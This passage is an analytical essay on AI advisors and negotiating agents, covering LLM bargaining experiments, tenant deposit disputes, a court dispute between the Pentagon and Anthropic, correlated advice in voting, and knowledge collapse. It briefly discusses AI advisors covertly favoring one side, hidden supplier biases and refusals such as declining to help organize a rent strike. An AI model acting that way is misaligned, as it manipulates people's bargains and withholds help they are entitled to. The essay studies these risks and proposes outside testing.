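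The difference from *Project Deal* may come from how much the instructions covered. Anthropic's employees mostly described a style in an interview of under ten minutes and Claude did the rest, whereas the car traders wrote and tested whole strategies. Detailed instructions can also make up for a weaker model. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than people at trading chips, because about 90% of its offers were one-for-one swaps. Zhu and colleagues gave agents built on the same model more elaborate instructions, and those agents did better than people.

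In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conduct 9,840 negotiations. In each, a buyer who knew how strong demand was bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest never did.

Within one company's family of models, stronger models got a larger share of the gain from a deal. Against the same seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9%, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Across companies, a model's capability was a poor predictor of its share. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable, but it kept only 27% of the gain when selling to other companies' best models. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A firm that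 buys one of these agents therefore also gets its tendency to favor buyers or sellers, probably without knowing it.

Patience mattered most. Each agent's instructions included a number for how much of the gain survived a round of delay, and both agents knew both numbers. These numbers explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. A classic model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein shows why. Two sides take turns making offers, and after each rejection the gain is worth only a fraction δ of what it was to each side. The side that makes the first offer gets

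(1 − δ of the other side) ÷ (1 − δ of one side × δ of the other).

If both fractions are 0.9, the first side gets 53%. If only that side's fraction rises to 0.99, its share rises to 92%. If both fractions rise to 0.99, its share is 50%.

A person's need for the money limits how long they can hold out for a better deal, but users can set an AI agent's patience in its instructions. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, connect this to Thomas Schelling's point that it can help to send a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than you are. They warn of a race to the bottom in which everyone chooses a tough agent and the agents destroy the gain they were meant to share. Liang and Xu's agents already took about three rounds to agree where theory predicted 1.25, and under the experiment's rules that delay wiped out 21% to 34% of the possible gain. The advantage of a patient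 agent may also be smaller outside the laboratory, because a landlord doesn't have to believe that a tenant's agent is in no hurry.

#### Rivals and common advisors

Most of these experiments paired one buyer with one seller. A landlord with ten applicants has a stronger position, because the landlord can refuse one and rent to another. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tested agents in a market where several competed for scarce demand. An agent that had learned only from isolated negotiations reached far fewer deals once rivals appeared. A version trained against rivals avoided that problem but failed because the data it was trained on didn't match the data it received in use.

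The same AI system can also advise both sides of a negotiation. In the experiment reported in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), two people first reached an agreement by themselves. Each then talked with the same AI system, which looked for a revision that would benefit both. Either person could reject the revision. That right protects both people from a worse deal, but it doesn't determine how they share the improvement. If a revision creates 10 extra units of value, dividing them 9 to 1 still leaves both people better off, so a shared advisor can favor one side while helping both.

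### Contesting a decision

In North's history of the United States, people who lost out under the existing rules had some access to remedies, though imperfect, and changed the rules by using them. Such remedies take time and money, so cheaper advice should matter most to people who had a good case but couldn't afford to pursue it.

Suppose a landlord keeps $600 of a tenant's deposit for paint, and the tenant has a 50% chance of winning it back in court. Suing would recover $300 on average. If finding the right form, preparing evidence and missing work would cost the tenant $350, they won't sue, and a landlord who knows this has no reason to offer anything. If a chatbot cuts that cost to $100, the claim is worth $200 to the tenant, while going to court would cost the landlord $300 on average plus $150 for a defense. Both are then better off settling for any amount between $200 and $450, and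 splitting the difference equally would give the tenant $325.

The landlord can use a chatbot too. Suppose it cuts the cost of a defense to $50 and produces better evidence, which lowers the tenant's chance of winning to 40%.

| Who uses AI | Tenant's chance | Claim's value to tenant | Landlord's expected loss | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | −$50 | None, since no claim | $0 |
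| Tenant | 50% | $200 | $450 | $325 |
| Both | 40% | $140 | $290 | $215 |

The landlord wins back only part of what the tenant gained, because the tenant's threat to sue is now believable unless their chance of winning falls below one in six. Cheap advice also helps people with poor cases. A tenant with a 20% chance of winning now has a claim worth $20, and a landlord without AI would do better to pay up to $270 than to fight it.

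Organizations have two advantages that this example leaves out. A letting agency handles hundreds of deposits, so it can write one set of instructions and reuse it. It can also settle the claims it expects to lose and take the rest to judgment, so courts mostly decide cases that favor landlords. Tenants would then recover more money while the case law moved against them. If making claims easier to bring also lengthens the wait for a hearing, the delay will hurt the side that needs the money sooner, usually the tenant.

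Large companies already use AI to renegotiate contracts that are too numerous for their staff to handle individually. Vaccaro and colleagues report that Walmart began doing this with its suppliers in 2022, using an automated system from Pactum. Liang and Xu put the number of suppliers in the thousands. A small supplier may gain from this, since the alternative might have been a standard contract with no negotiation. But it may also face a better agent than it can afford, and the experience of the employees with Haiku suggests that it might not notice the disadvantage.

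Individuals will benefit unevenly because many still don't use chatbots, and those who do differ in how well they instruct them. Court and agency records could show whether cheaper advice reaches people who previously gave up on their claims, including how many more people file and how many of them win. The records could also show whether organizations then change their practices or only how they defend against claims.

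### Influence over what seems reasonable

A company that supplies an AI advisor can affect bargains it takes no part in. It chooses defaults, such as whether a tenant's draft letter asks for the whole deposit back or proposes a compromise. It decides what the advisor refuses to do, and a refusal to help organize a rent strike removes an option a tenants' union might have used. It also influences framing. If an answer lists three possible requests and leaves out interest on the deposit, asking for interest seems odd.

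A chatbot can shift bargaining power without saying anything false. If its default letter led a million tenants to each settle for $10 less than they otherwise would, landlords would gain $10 million in total, but no tenant would lose enough to investigate. Participants in *Project Deal* overlooked price differences of a few dollars even when they could compare the results of four markets.

The influence may also be unintended. For example, the lean toward existing policies in the Waterloo experiments favors whoever benefits from those policies. The training weights in the model of Ann and Ben similarly shifted influence between people who had never bargained with each other.

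Governments have tried to set the political content of AI answers directly. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require it to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* required agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order covers only what the government buys, but a company that sells one model to everybody has a reason to train it to meet a very large customer's requirements. Deciding which answer about rent control counts as neutral is also a form of power.

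### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute about a supplier's influence over its models went before American courts. Anthropic allowed national security uses of Claude, but its contracts still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to require that AI contracts permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused in February. In March, Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

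On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

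Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote switch in Claude. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas had remarked that AI would be totally different in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In the parallel California case, the government also worried about undisclosed guardrails that implemented the company's private view of morality, according to Lawfare's summary.

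Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate subversion and deception, which an openly stated contract term does not involve. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

The California court had reached a different result in August, on a separate designation under a narrower law. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record for its actions "slim". The appeals court said it did not dispute the California court's reading of the narrower law.

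On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

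Anthropic and the government were also bargaining, and their outside options explain much of what they argued about. Anthropic's lawyer said that the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That was the government's outside option. The supply-risk designation made Anthropic's outside options worse by keeping military contractors from using Claude in the department's systems. Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

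In the earlier example, a buyer who could lower the seller's option from 20 to −40 would raise their own share from 40 to 70. The majority held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's political advocacy. It didn't accept that the designation was punishment.

The majority's description of training applies to every customer, even though the case concerned weapons and surveillance rather than advice to households. If the Pentagon, with its lawyers and engineers, can't be sure how the next version of Claude will behave, a tenant can't either. The majority did not, however, find that Anthropic had secretly altered Claude against the government. The dispute also shows that a government can have more power over an AI supplier than the supplier has over its model.

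### What holds suppliers back

Users can switch chatbots, as recent shifts in market share suggest, and a company that openly favored landlords would probably lose its tenant users quickly. Competition is much less effective against bias that users can't see. It may even reward some hidden biases, because people like chatbots that agree with them. It also does little when all suppliers face the same pressure, as Judge Henderson feared they would.

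Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give users more control. An organization can keep one version for as long as it likes and change its behavior through further training, without the developer's permission. A tenants' union could adapt such a model to argue for tenants. But the adapted model would still reflect some of the developer's choices, and without updates it would gradually fall behind changes in the law and competing models. Few tenants will run their own model, so most would depend on the union or a company to run one for them.

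Outside testing can find a bias that no user would notice. A single user might ask about a deposit once in ten years, but a tester could send the same thousand deposit disputes to the old and new versions of a chatbot and compare the settlements they recommend. If the recommended amounts have a standard deviation of $20, detecting a $2 shift with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 1,600 answers from each version, which a laboratory can collect in an afternoon.

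Comparing versions of an advisor reveals changes but misses a bias that was there from the start, and comparing different companies' advisors misses a bias they all share. To detect these biases, testers need an independent standard. Liang and Xu used the predictions of game theory, and for deposits testers could use what courts award. Neither standard establishes what a fair division would be. Court awards reflect existing law, which landlords may have had more power than tenants to shape.

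## How disagreement helps institutions find and correct errors

A deposit law can work badly even when every landlord and tenant understands it correctly. Somebody then has to discover the problem and persuade others to change the law. Douglass North thought that a society's skill at finding and correcting such problems mattered more for long-run growth than how well it used its resources at any one moment. If AI advice makes beliefs more alike, fewer people may be able to start a correction.

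### Trying many rules and dropping the failures

North called this skill adaptive efficiency. In *Privatization, Incentives and Economic Performance*, he contrasted it with allocative efficiency, which means getting the most out of known resources. A city improves its allocative efficiency by assigning court clerks so that they clear as many deposit claims as possible. It shows adaptive efficiency by finding out whether deposit disputes should go to court at all.

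North wrote that because nobody knows the right answer in advance, the society that "permits the maximum generation of trials" has the best chance of solving its problems over time. He credited the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central authority can collect all the knowledge that millions of people hold separately. North noted elsewhere that Hayek also saw a society's customs as what remained after a long process of trial and error.

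Trying different solutions helps only if people drop the ones that fail. Bankruptcy law does this for firms, and North thought that societies need similar rules for failed political organizations. Such rules are harder to establish because organizations defend the rules they depend on. People may also keep choosing the same kind of failing solution because it suits their ideology.

In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance Through Time*, North (1994) attributed Western Europe's rise partly to competition among its many small states. He also acknowledged that nobody knows how to quickly create adaptive efficiency, the ability of a society's institutions to adjust to shocks and change, so a society that lost it might need a long time to get it back.

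### Four steps from a failure to a new rule

To correct a bad rule, someone has to notice that it is failing, say so, propose an alternative and get others to try it, and varied beliefs help at each of these steps.

People notice a failure when it conflicts with what they expected, so noticing depends less on the overall spread of beliefs than on whether a few people still hold an unusual one. Suppose landlords charge an unlawful cleaning fee in 1,000 tenancies a year, and 20 of the tenants doubt that it is legal. If each doubter has a 10% chance of going to court, the chance that a judge hears at least one case is 88%. If a chatbot convinces all but two of the doubters that the fee is normal, the chance falls to 19%. But a drop from 400 doubters to 200 would make almost no difference, since a case would be nearly certain either way.

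People find it easier to voice disagreement when they have an ally. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors all give the same wrong answer, and they went along with the group about a third of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, they conformed about a quarter as often. Similarly, a tenant who doubts a cleaning charge might speak up after finding a neighbor who doubts it too. Such a neighbor is harder to find if the neighbors have also read that the charge is normal, although a chatbot that mentions the opposing view could give the tenant some of that support.

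People with different experience also propose different alternatives. A tenant who has lived abroad may suggest that an inspector photograph each flat before anyone moves in, an idea that might not occur to someone who has only known the local system.

Finally, somebody has to try the alternative. Suppose 50 city councils are considering a new deposit rule, and each has an independent 5% chance of adopting it. The chance that at least one city tries it is 92%. If all 50 follow one advisor that has a 5% chance of recommending the rule, that chance falls to 5%. On average, 2.5 cities try the rule in both cases, but with a common advisor either every city tries it or none does, and if every city does, none is left for comparison. The Waterloo researchers found a lean toward existing policies, which would make a trial even less likely.

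Varied opinions are no use if nobody can act on them. In *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance*, North (1990) gave the example of seventeenth-century Spain, where reformers saw the country's decline and wrote many tracts about it. In 1623 a royal commission recommended, among other things, a new bank, taxes to encourage earlier marriage, and a ban on teaching Latin in small towns. The government carried out almost none of this, and the movement's only achievement was reportedly the abolition of the ruff collar.

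### Voting with a common advisor

A vote shows how advice that improves each person's judgment can make a group's judgment worse. Suppose an assembly of 101 members has to decide whether a new deposit scheme would reduce disputes. Each member has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least 51 members are, which has probability

Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 51 to 101.

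In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet discovered that a large group of fairly poor judges can be very accurate together, because their individual errors mostly cancel out.

Now suppose an advisor is right 80% of the time, and some members vote as it recommends.

| Members who follow the advisor | Average member is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 62% | 96% |
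| 20 | 64% | 87% |
| 40 | 68% | 80% |
| 101 | 80% | 80% |

When 20 of 101 members follow an advisor that is right 80% of the time, the majority is almost always right when the advisor is. When the advisor is wrong, the majority is right only if at least 51 of the other 81 members are, which happens about a third of the time. The majority is therefore right about 87% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.33). With 40 followers, at least 51 of the remaining 61 members would have to be right to outvote a wrong advisor, which almost never happens. The advisor can therefore effectively decide the outcome even when fewer than half the members follow it, without anyone intending this.

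Each member still has good reason to follow the advisor, because it raises their own accuracy from 60% to 80%. The loss is to the assembly as a whole, and no member can see it by checking their own record.

The harm comes from the shared error. If each member had a separate advisor that was right 80% of the time, and the advisors' errors were independent, the majority would almost never be wrong. With three such advisors, each followed by about a third of the members, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that chatbots often make the same mistakes, so real ones would probably do worse.

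#### Counting independent opinions

A formula from statistics shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a large group. It applies when people average numerical estimates, such as how many weeks a deposit claim takes. If *n* people are equally accurate and their errors are correlated, their average is as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent people:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation).

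| Correlation between two people's errors | Effective number out of 101 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 101 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |

Adding people soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.1, even a million people count as no more than ten.

The correlation can also be too small to notice. If 20 of the 101 people copy one estimate from a chatbot that is no more accurate than they are, and the rest judge independently, the average correlation between two people's estimates is only about 0.04, but the group counts as about 21 independent people.

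#### When following the advisor is better

An advisor that everyone follows improves the group's decision if it is right more often than the majority would have been. In the example, it would need to be right more than 98% of the time. That high threshold depends on having many independent voters who are each right more often than not.

| Members | Each member is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
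| 5 | 60% | 68% |
| 15 | 60% | 79% |
| 101 | 60% | 98% |
| 101 | 55% | 84% |
| 101 | 52% | 66% |
| 101 | 45% | 16% |

A committee of 15 would do slightly better by following the 80% advisor than by voting. When most people share a misconception, as in the last row, voting makes the result much worse, and almost any decent advisor would help.

People's errors were already correlated before they had chatbots, because they went to similar schools and read the same newspapers. If that correlation was 0.1, the assembly had the equivalent of roughly nine independent opinions. A majority of nine independent members who are each right 60% of the time is right 73% of the time, so the advisor that is right 80% of the time would be an improvement. This comparison is rough because the formula for the number of independent opinions applies to averages, not votes. Whether a common advisor harms a group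 depends heavily on how independent its members were before they used it.

Ideally, the assembly would count the advisor as one more opinion, weighted by its accuracy. When judges vote independently, each vote's best weight is the logarithm of that judge's odds of being right. An advisor that is right 80% of the time would get ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 3.4 times the weight of a member who is right 60% of the time. This is far less influence than the advisor has with 40 followers.

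### Settling on an answer too early

Institutions keep learning. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, James March (1991) simulated an organization whose members learn from a common code, meaning its accepted beliefs and procedures. Reality had 30 features, each either +1 or −1. For each feature, each of the 50 members believed it was +1, believed it was −1, or had no belief. In every round, members adopted some of the code's beliefs, and the code moved toward the beliefs of members whose beliefs were more accurate than the code's.

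"Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning" (March, 1991) simulates an organization whose members adopt beliefs from a shared code, while the code is revised to reflect the beliefs of members who are better informed. Organizations whose members learned quickly from the code ended up knowing less. Once everybody agreed with the code, nobody was left who could correct it, so its remaining errors became permanent. Slow learners kept their unusual beliefs long enough for the correct ones to be added to the code. When members learned quickly, a moderate flow of newcomers also helped. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but what they did know was less likely to be in the code already. When reality kept changing, the beliefs of an organization without newcomers gradually became less accurate.

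An AI advisor that learns from its users' writing resembles March's code, except that the code learned from the members who knew more than it did, while the advisor may learn most from whoever posts most. Training on verified results, such as court records, would reduce this disadvantage.

Scientists who share results too freely can also settle on an answer too early. Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) gives stomach ulcers as an example. After a large 1954 study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and were right.

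In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two methods without knowing which is better. Each uses the method that currently looks better, sees the results of the colleagues they are connected to, and updates their beliefs. When everyone sees everyone's results, a run of bad luck can lead them all to abandon the better method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would change their minds. Groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right. Stubbornness also helped, except in groups with few connections, which then stayed divided for too long.

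Suppose a new way of settling deposit disputes satisfies both sides 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the old way. Ten cities each try it on ten disputes, and a city drops it if it satisfies both sides in fewer than five. The table also shows what happens if the new way works only 40% of the time.

| How the cities decide | All drop a better method | A given city keeps a worse method |
|---|---|---|
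| All copy the first city's verdict | 17% | 37% |
| Each goes by its own results | Almost never | 37% |
| All pool their 100 results first | 2% | 3% |

If each city goes by its own results, the cities are unlikely to all abandon a good idea, but several will keep a bad one for a while. Pooling the evidence works well for both good and bad ideas. A shared advisor would therefore help if it gathered all 100 results before the cities decided, but it would do harm if it learned of the first city's failure and advised the other nine not to try the idea.

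Zollman's result also has limits. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that fewer connections helped only when the problem was hard, such as when the two methods were nearly equal or the scientists had little data. Otherwise, sharing more made groups faster with little loss of accuracy. Many rules may be hard to judge in this sense, since a city might need years to see whether a new deposit scheme works slightly better than the old one.

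### How far the case for diversity goes

Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known argument for varied thinking in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). They simulated problem solvers searching for the highest number on a ring of 2,000 random numbers. Each solver had three step sizes, such as 2, 7 and 11. It checked the numbers that many places ahead of its position, moved whenever one was higher, and stopped when none was. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped.

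A group of ten solvers chosen at random found higher numbers on average than a group of the ten best individual solvers. The best solvers had similar rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group will almost certainly beat a group of the best solvers.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem establishes very little. It assumes that wherever one solver gets stuck, another can make progress, so a large enough random group is bound to find the best answer. But the group of best individuals is in effect made up of copies of one solver, who sometimes gets stuck. Thompson also thought the simulation showed the benefit of randomness more than of diversity.

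The kind of problem also matters. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), using numbers that varied more smoothly around the ring. Solvers who did well on one problem tended to do well on others, and groups of the best could beat random groups. On a completely random ring, success on one problem barely predicts success on the next, so choosing a random group over the best solvers loses hardly any expertise.

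The problem solvers in Hong and Page's model also agree on which answer is better as soon as one of them finds it. Landlords and tenants may disagree about a proposal that moves money from one side to the other, and more ideas won't settle which side should have it.

Disagreement about settled facts mostly does harm, as when a landlord who is plainly wrong about the law starts a pointless dispute. Shared beliefs also make order easier to maintain, as North recognized, although he thought conformity was harmful in the long run because it hindered change.

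People sometimes treat a question as settled when it is not, as most doctors once did with the cause of ulcers. An institution may need only a little dissent to guard against this, because a few doubters can be enough to expose a bad rule. Those doubters also need a way to test their doubts, and they don't help correct errors if they only repeat an old mistake.

### Courts, universities and the press

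*How AI Destroys Institutions*, a paper by law professors Hartzog and Silbey first posted in December 2025, makes the much broader claim that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions". It argues that the great strength of law, higher education and the press is their ability to adapt while keeping people's trust, and that AI erodes expertise, removes the points at which people stop and object, and isolates colleagues from one another.

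In one example, the tax office bills someone for $100,000 because its AI system has found unpaid taxes, but nobody can explain how the system found them. Without reasons, the taxpayer can't object by pointing to a mistake, and other taxpayers can't tell whether the same mistake affects them.

Hartzog and Silbey also worry about losing people who are willing to disobey. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and didn't report it to his superiors. They argue that an AI system has nothing at stake, so its objections carry no weight. That seems too strong, since an AI system could flag a suspicious warning and a commander could take it seriously. The formula for correlated errors suggests a different worry, that copies of one system at every post would probably all make the same decision, while another officer might have decided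 differently from Petrov.

Courts often discover mistakes by disagreeing. The US Supreme Court, for example, often takes up questions that federal appeals courts have answered differently. If judges everywhere got the same reading of a statute from the same model, they could all adopt the same mistake, and no conflict would alert the Supreme Court to it. But AI advice can also bring in cases from tenants who could not otherwise afford to sue, which would show judges failures they had not seen before.

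This second possibility is close to the reply by Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School. The abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* raises the question of what AI is being compared with when people say it destroys institutions. Perlman thinks Hartzog and Silbey are comparing AI with institutions as they ought to work. Many people with a legal problem have no lawyer, so their alternative to imperfect AI help is no help.

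Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He reads Perlman as weighing harms against benefits, and Hartzog and Silbey as in effect calling for precaution because the damage could be catastrophic and irreversible. Horwitz also thinks commitment to institutions' roles and rules was weakening before AI arrived, and that AI may be speeding up the decline.

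Universities rely on peer review, in which other experts judge a paper before a journal publishes it. Three referees whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.5 independent referees, and the errors of referees who consult the same model could be at least that correlated. An editor who received three favorable reports from such referees would be more confident than the evidence justified. But AI may also catch mistakes that no referee had time to look for, so one shared model could still be better than three hurried referees.

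Hartzog and Silbey add that AI pushes researchers toward questions with numerical answers and sidelines exceptional ideas. Their view that AI rarely produces original ideas is no longer true, but a thousand researchers who get original ideas from the same system might all pursue the same few.

Journalists need the judgment to ask the right questions and the courage to put them to powerful people. Refuting a false story usually takes far more effort than producing one. AI makes text easy to produce, so false stories can bury real reports of failure. But AI also lets a local reporter search thousands of court files for unlawful deposit charges, which few newsrooms could do before. If every newsroom ran that search with the same model, they would probably find and miss many of the same stories.

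In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus praised the paper highly but pointed out that its criticism applies to current generative AI, not to every possible kind. Both sides base much of their case on examples and general reasoning, and they disagree most sharply about speed and direction. Researchers could measure these by recording how long unlawful charges persist before a court strikes them down, or how long flawed papers stand before a journal retracts them, and comparing places where people rely on AI to different degrees.

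### Investors who receive the same signal

Disagreement also helps correct prices in financial markets. An investor who thinks a share is too expensive sells it to someone who doesn't, and the sale pushes the price down. If most investors rely on similar AI systems, fewer of them will bet against a shared mistake.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, built a model of this. Each AI-driven investor's estimate of an asset's value contains some error of its own and some that all the AI systems share. The systems' trades move prices, and those prices then affect both the value the systems are trying to predict and the data that developers use to retrain them. The central quantity is

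coupling = (adoption × similarity × feedback) ÷ price impact,

where price impact is how far a trade of a given size moves the price. Losses in extreme events grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − coupling).

Meng and Chen use American data to estimate AI adoption at 0.70, similarity at 0.60 and feedback at 0.28, which they say puts the coupling between 0.15 and 0.35. Coupling in that range makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. In their model, price impact falls as more investors adopt AI, so the added losses grow faster than adoption does. Halving adoption would cut the upper figure from 54% to at most 21%.

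Similar beliefs multiply losses only if acting on them changes what investors later observe. Without this feedback, the coupling is zero, and shared errors make prices more volatile but don't multiply losses.

Meng and Chen compared how widely returns varied among AI-driven investors and among human investors in calm and stressful periods, using 99.5 million holdings reported by 10,957 investment managers from 2013 to 2024. Among AI-driven investors, the spread was 1.08 times as large under stress, which was not a significant change. Among human investors, it was 1.41 times as large. This fits their prediction that AI-driven investors make similar errors in good times and bad, though the period included few crises.

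The range of 18% to 54% comes from the model, not from measured losses. Meng and Chen inferred adoption from a trend toward similar portfolios, which could also have other causes, such as the popularity of index investing. They estimated feedback from how slowly gaps between price and value closed, and acknowledge that a causal estimate would require an outside disruption to the AI systems' predictions. Most of the data also predate the widespread use of chatbots, so the results are more relevant to trading algorithms than to AI advisors. Meng and Chen add that AI can make prices more accurate when the systems differ, the feedback is weak or fewer investors use them.

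## Whether people with AI advisors keep learning for themselves

A tenant who disputes a deposit without a chatbot usually learns how the law treats wear and how it applies to their own walls. Knowing how it applies to their walls helps them at once, and they may pass on what they learned about the law to a neighbor or a forum. A tenant whose chatbot writes the letter may do just as well without learning much, and then has little to pass on. In this case people stop collecting independent evidence, whereas in the earlier model of an advisor trained on its users' beliefs, they lost it by averaging it.

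### How good advice could use up shared knowledge

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (February 2026), Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of one person's case, such as a patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both. In their model, knowing the case is useless without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who sees the symptoms but misunderstands the disease can't treat it.

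When people make an effort to learn something for their own case, they also add a little to general knowledge, which mostly benefits others. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug gains from fixing it but gets little from writing it up for strangers.

With some constants left out, the main equations are:

personal knowledge = starting knowledge + *e* + *A*

value of a decision = *P*(general) × *P*(personal) − cost of effort

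1 ÷ general knowledge next period = 1 ÷ (general knowledge now + *N* × *e*) + *d*

*e* is each person's effort, *A* is the accuracy of the AI's advice about their case, and *N* is the number of people who pool what they learn. Knowledge is measured as a precision, as in the earlier example of landlords and their guide, and *P* is the chance that an estimate of that precision is close enough to the truth. *d* reflects how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge outdated.

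AI advice makes effort less rewarding because it supplies much of what the effort would have produced. People who cut their effort are better off at the time, but *N* × *e* falls and the next generation inherits less general knowledge. That generation then has less reason to learn, because general knowledge multiplies the value of knowing one's own case.

How much general knowledge is lost depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge shrinks as AI gets more accurate, but it settles above zero. If the elasticity is above 4, there are two stable outcomes, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none, and a tipping point between them. In that case, once AI passes a certain accuracy, only the outcome with no general knowledge remains.

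The table applies the equations to an invented community of 10,000 people who pool what they learn, with an elasticity of 5 and *d* at 0.25. The community slides toward knowing nothing if the chance of getting the general part right is below the tipping point.

| AI accuracy (*A*) | Personal part right | General part right in the long run | Both right | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 95% | 50% | Under 1% |
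| 0.25 | 61% | 94% | 58% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 89% | 61% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 74% | 73% | 54% | 27% |
| 1 | 78% | 0% | 0% | No level is safe |

Moderately accurate advice helps this community, but very accurate advice severely harms it. A small increase in accuracy can make the difference, since people still get the general part right about half the time just below 0.82 and eventually lose all general knowledge just above it. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, long-run welfare is highest when the advice has limited accuracy, whether the elasticity is above or below 4.

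Better pooling of what people learn has the opposite effect. Forums, professional networks and open archives make each person's effort useful to more people, and the larger stock of general knowledge then makes effort more rewarding. If 100,000 people pooled their knowledge instead of 10,000, the community in the last row would get both parts right 70% of the time instead of never. But returns diminish, because the accuracy that very large communities can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of *N*.

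Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In their model, each person can do a shared task, leave it to AI or do nothing. Choosing AI can be sensible for each person and still make everyone worse off, because later AI models train on the AI-written results and get worse.

### Making advice less accurate on purpose

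Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator add random errors to AI recommendations in two phases. In the first, the regulator withholds the recommendations so that people have to learn for themselves until general knowledge has recovered. In the second, it allows them again but permanently caps their accuracy at the level best in the long run.

According to the paper, a society with enough general knowledge can skip the first phase of the two-phase policy. The community in the table would need only the cap if it began at the 95% in the first row. MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), however, calls a two-phase policy necessary in general.

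The model also understates the harm the proposal would do, because it measures policies by average welfare over an endless future. The harm from a temporary ban therefore has no effect on the result, however many people make worse decisions while it lasts. A real regulator would have to explain to today's tenants and patients why they should get worse advice for the benefit of later generations.

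Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, see the main objection to the cap as political. No company wants to make its product worse, and a general cap would need international agreement on a quantity that is hard to define and verify. They think limits within particular professions are more realistic, since some professions already regulate how members give advice. They would rather strengthen the pooling of human knowledge.

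But someone has to pay for pooling. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that the model overlooks how markets reward private predictions about individuals and underpay people who check and explain things for everyone. He wants public institutions, such as universities and civic bodies, to reward verification. Such rewards would help with deposits, since no company earns much by publishing how local judges treat faded paint.

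### Experts, professionals and other people the model leaves out

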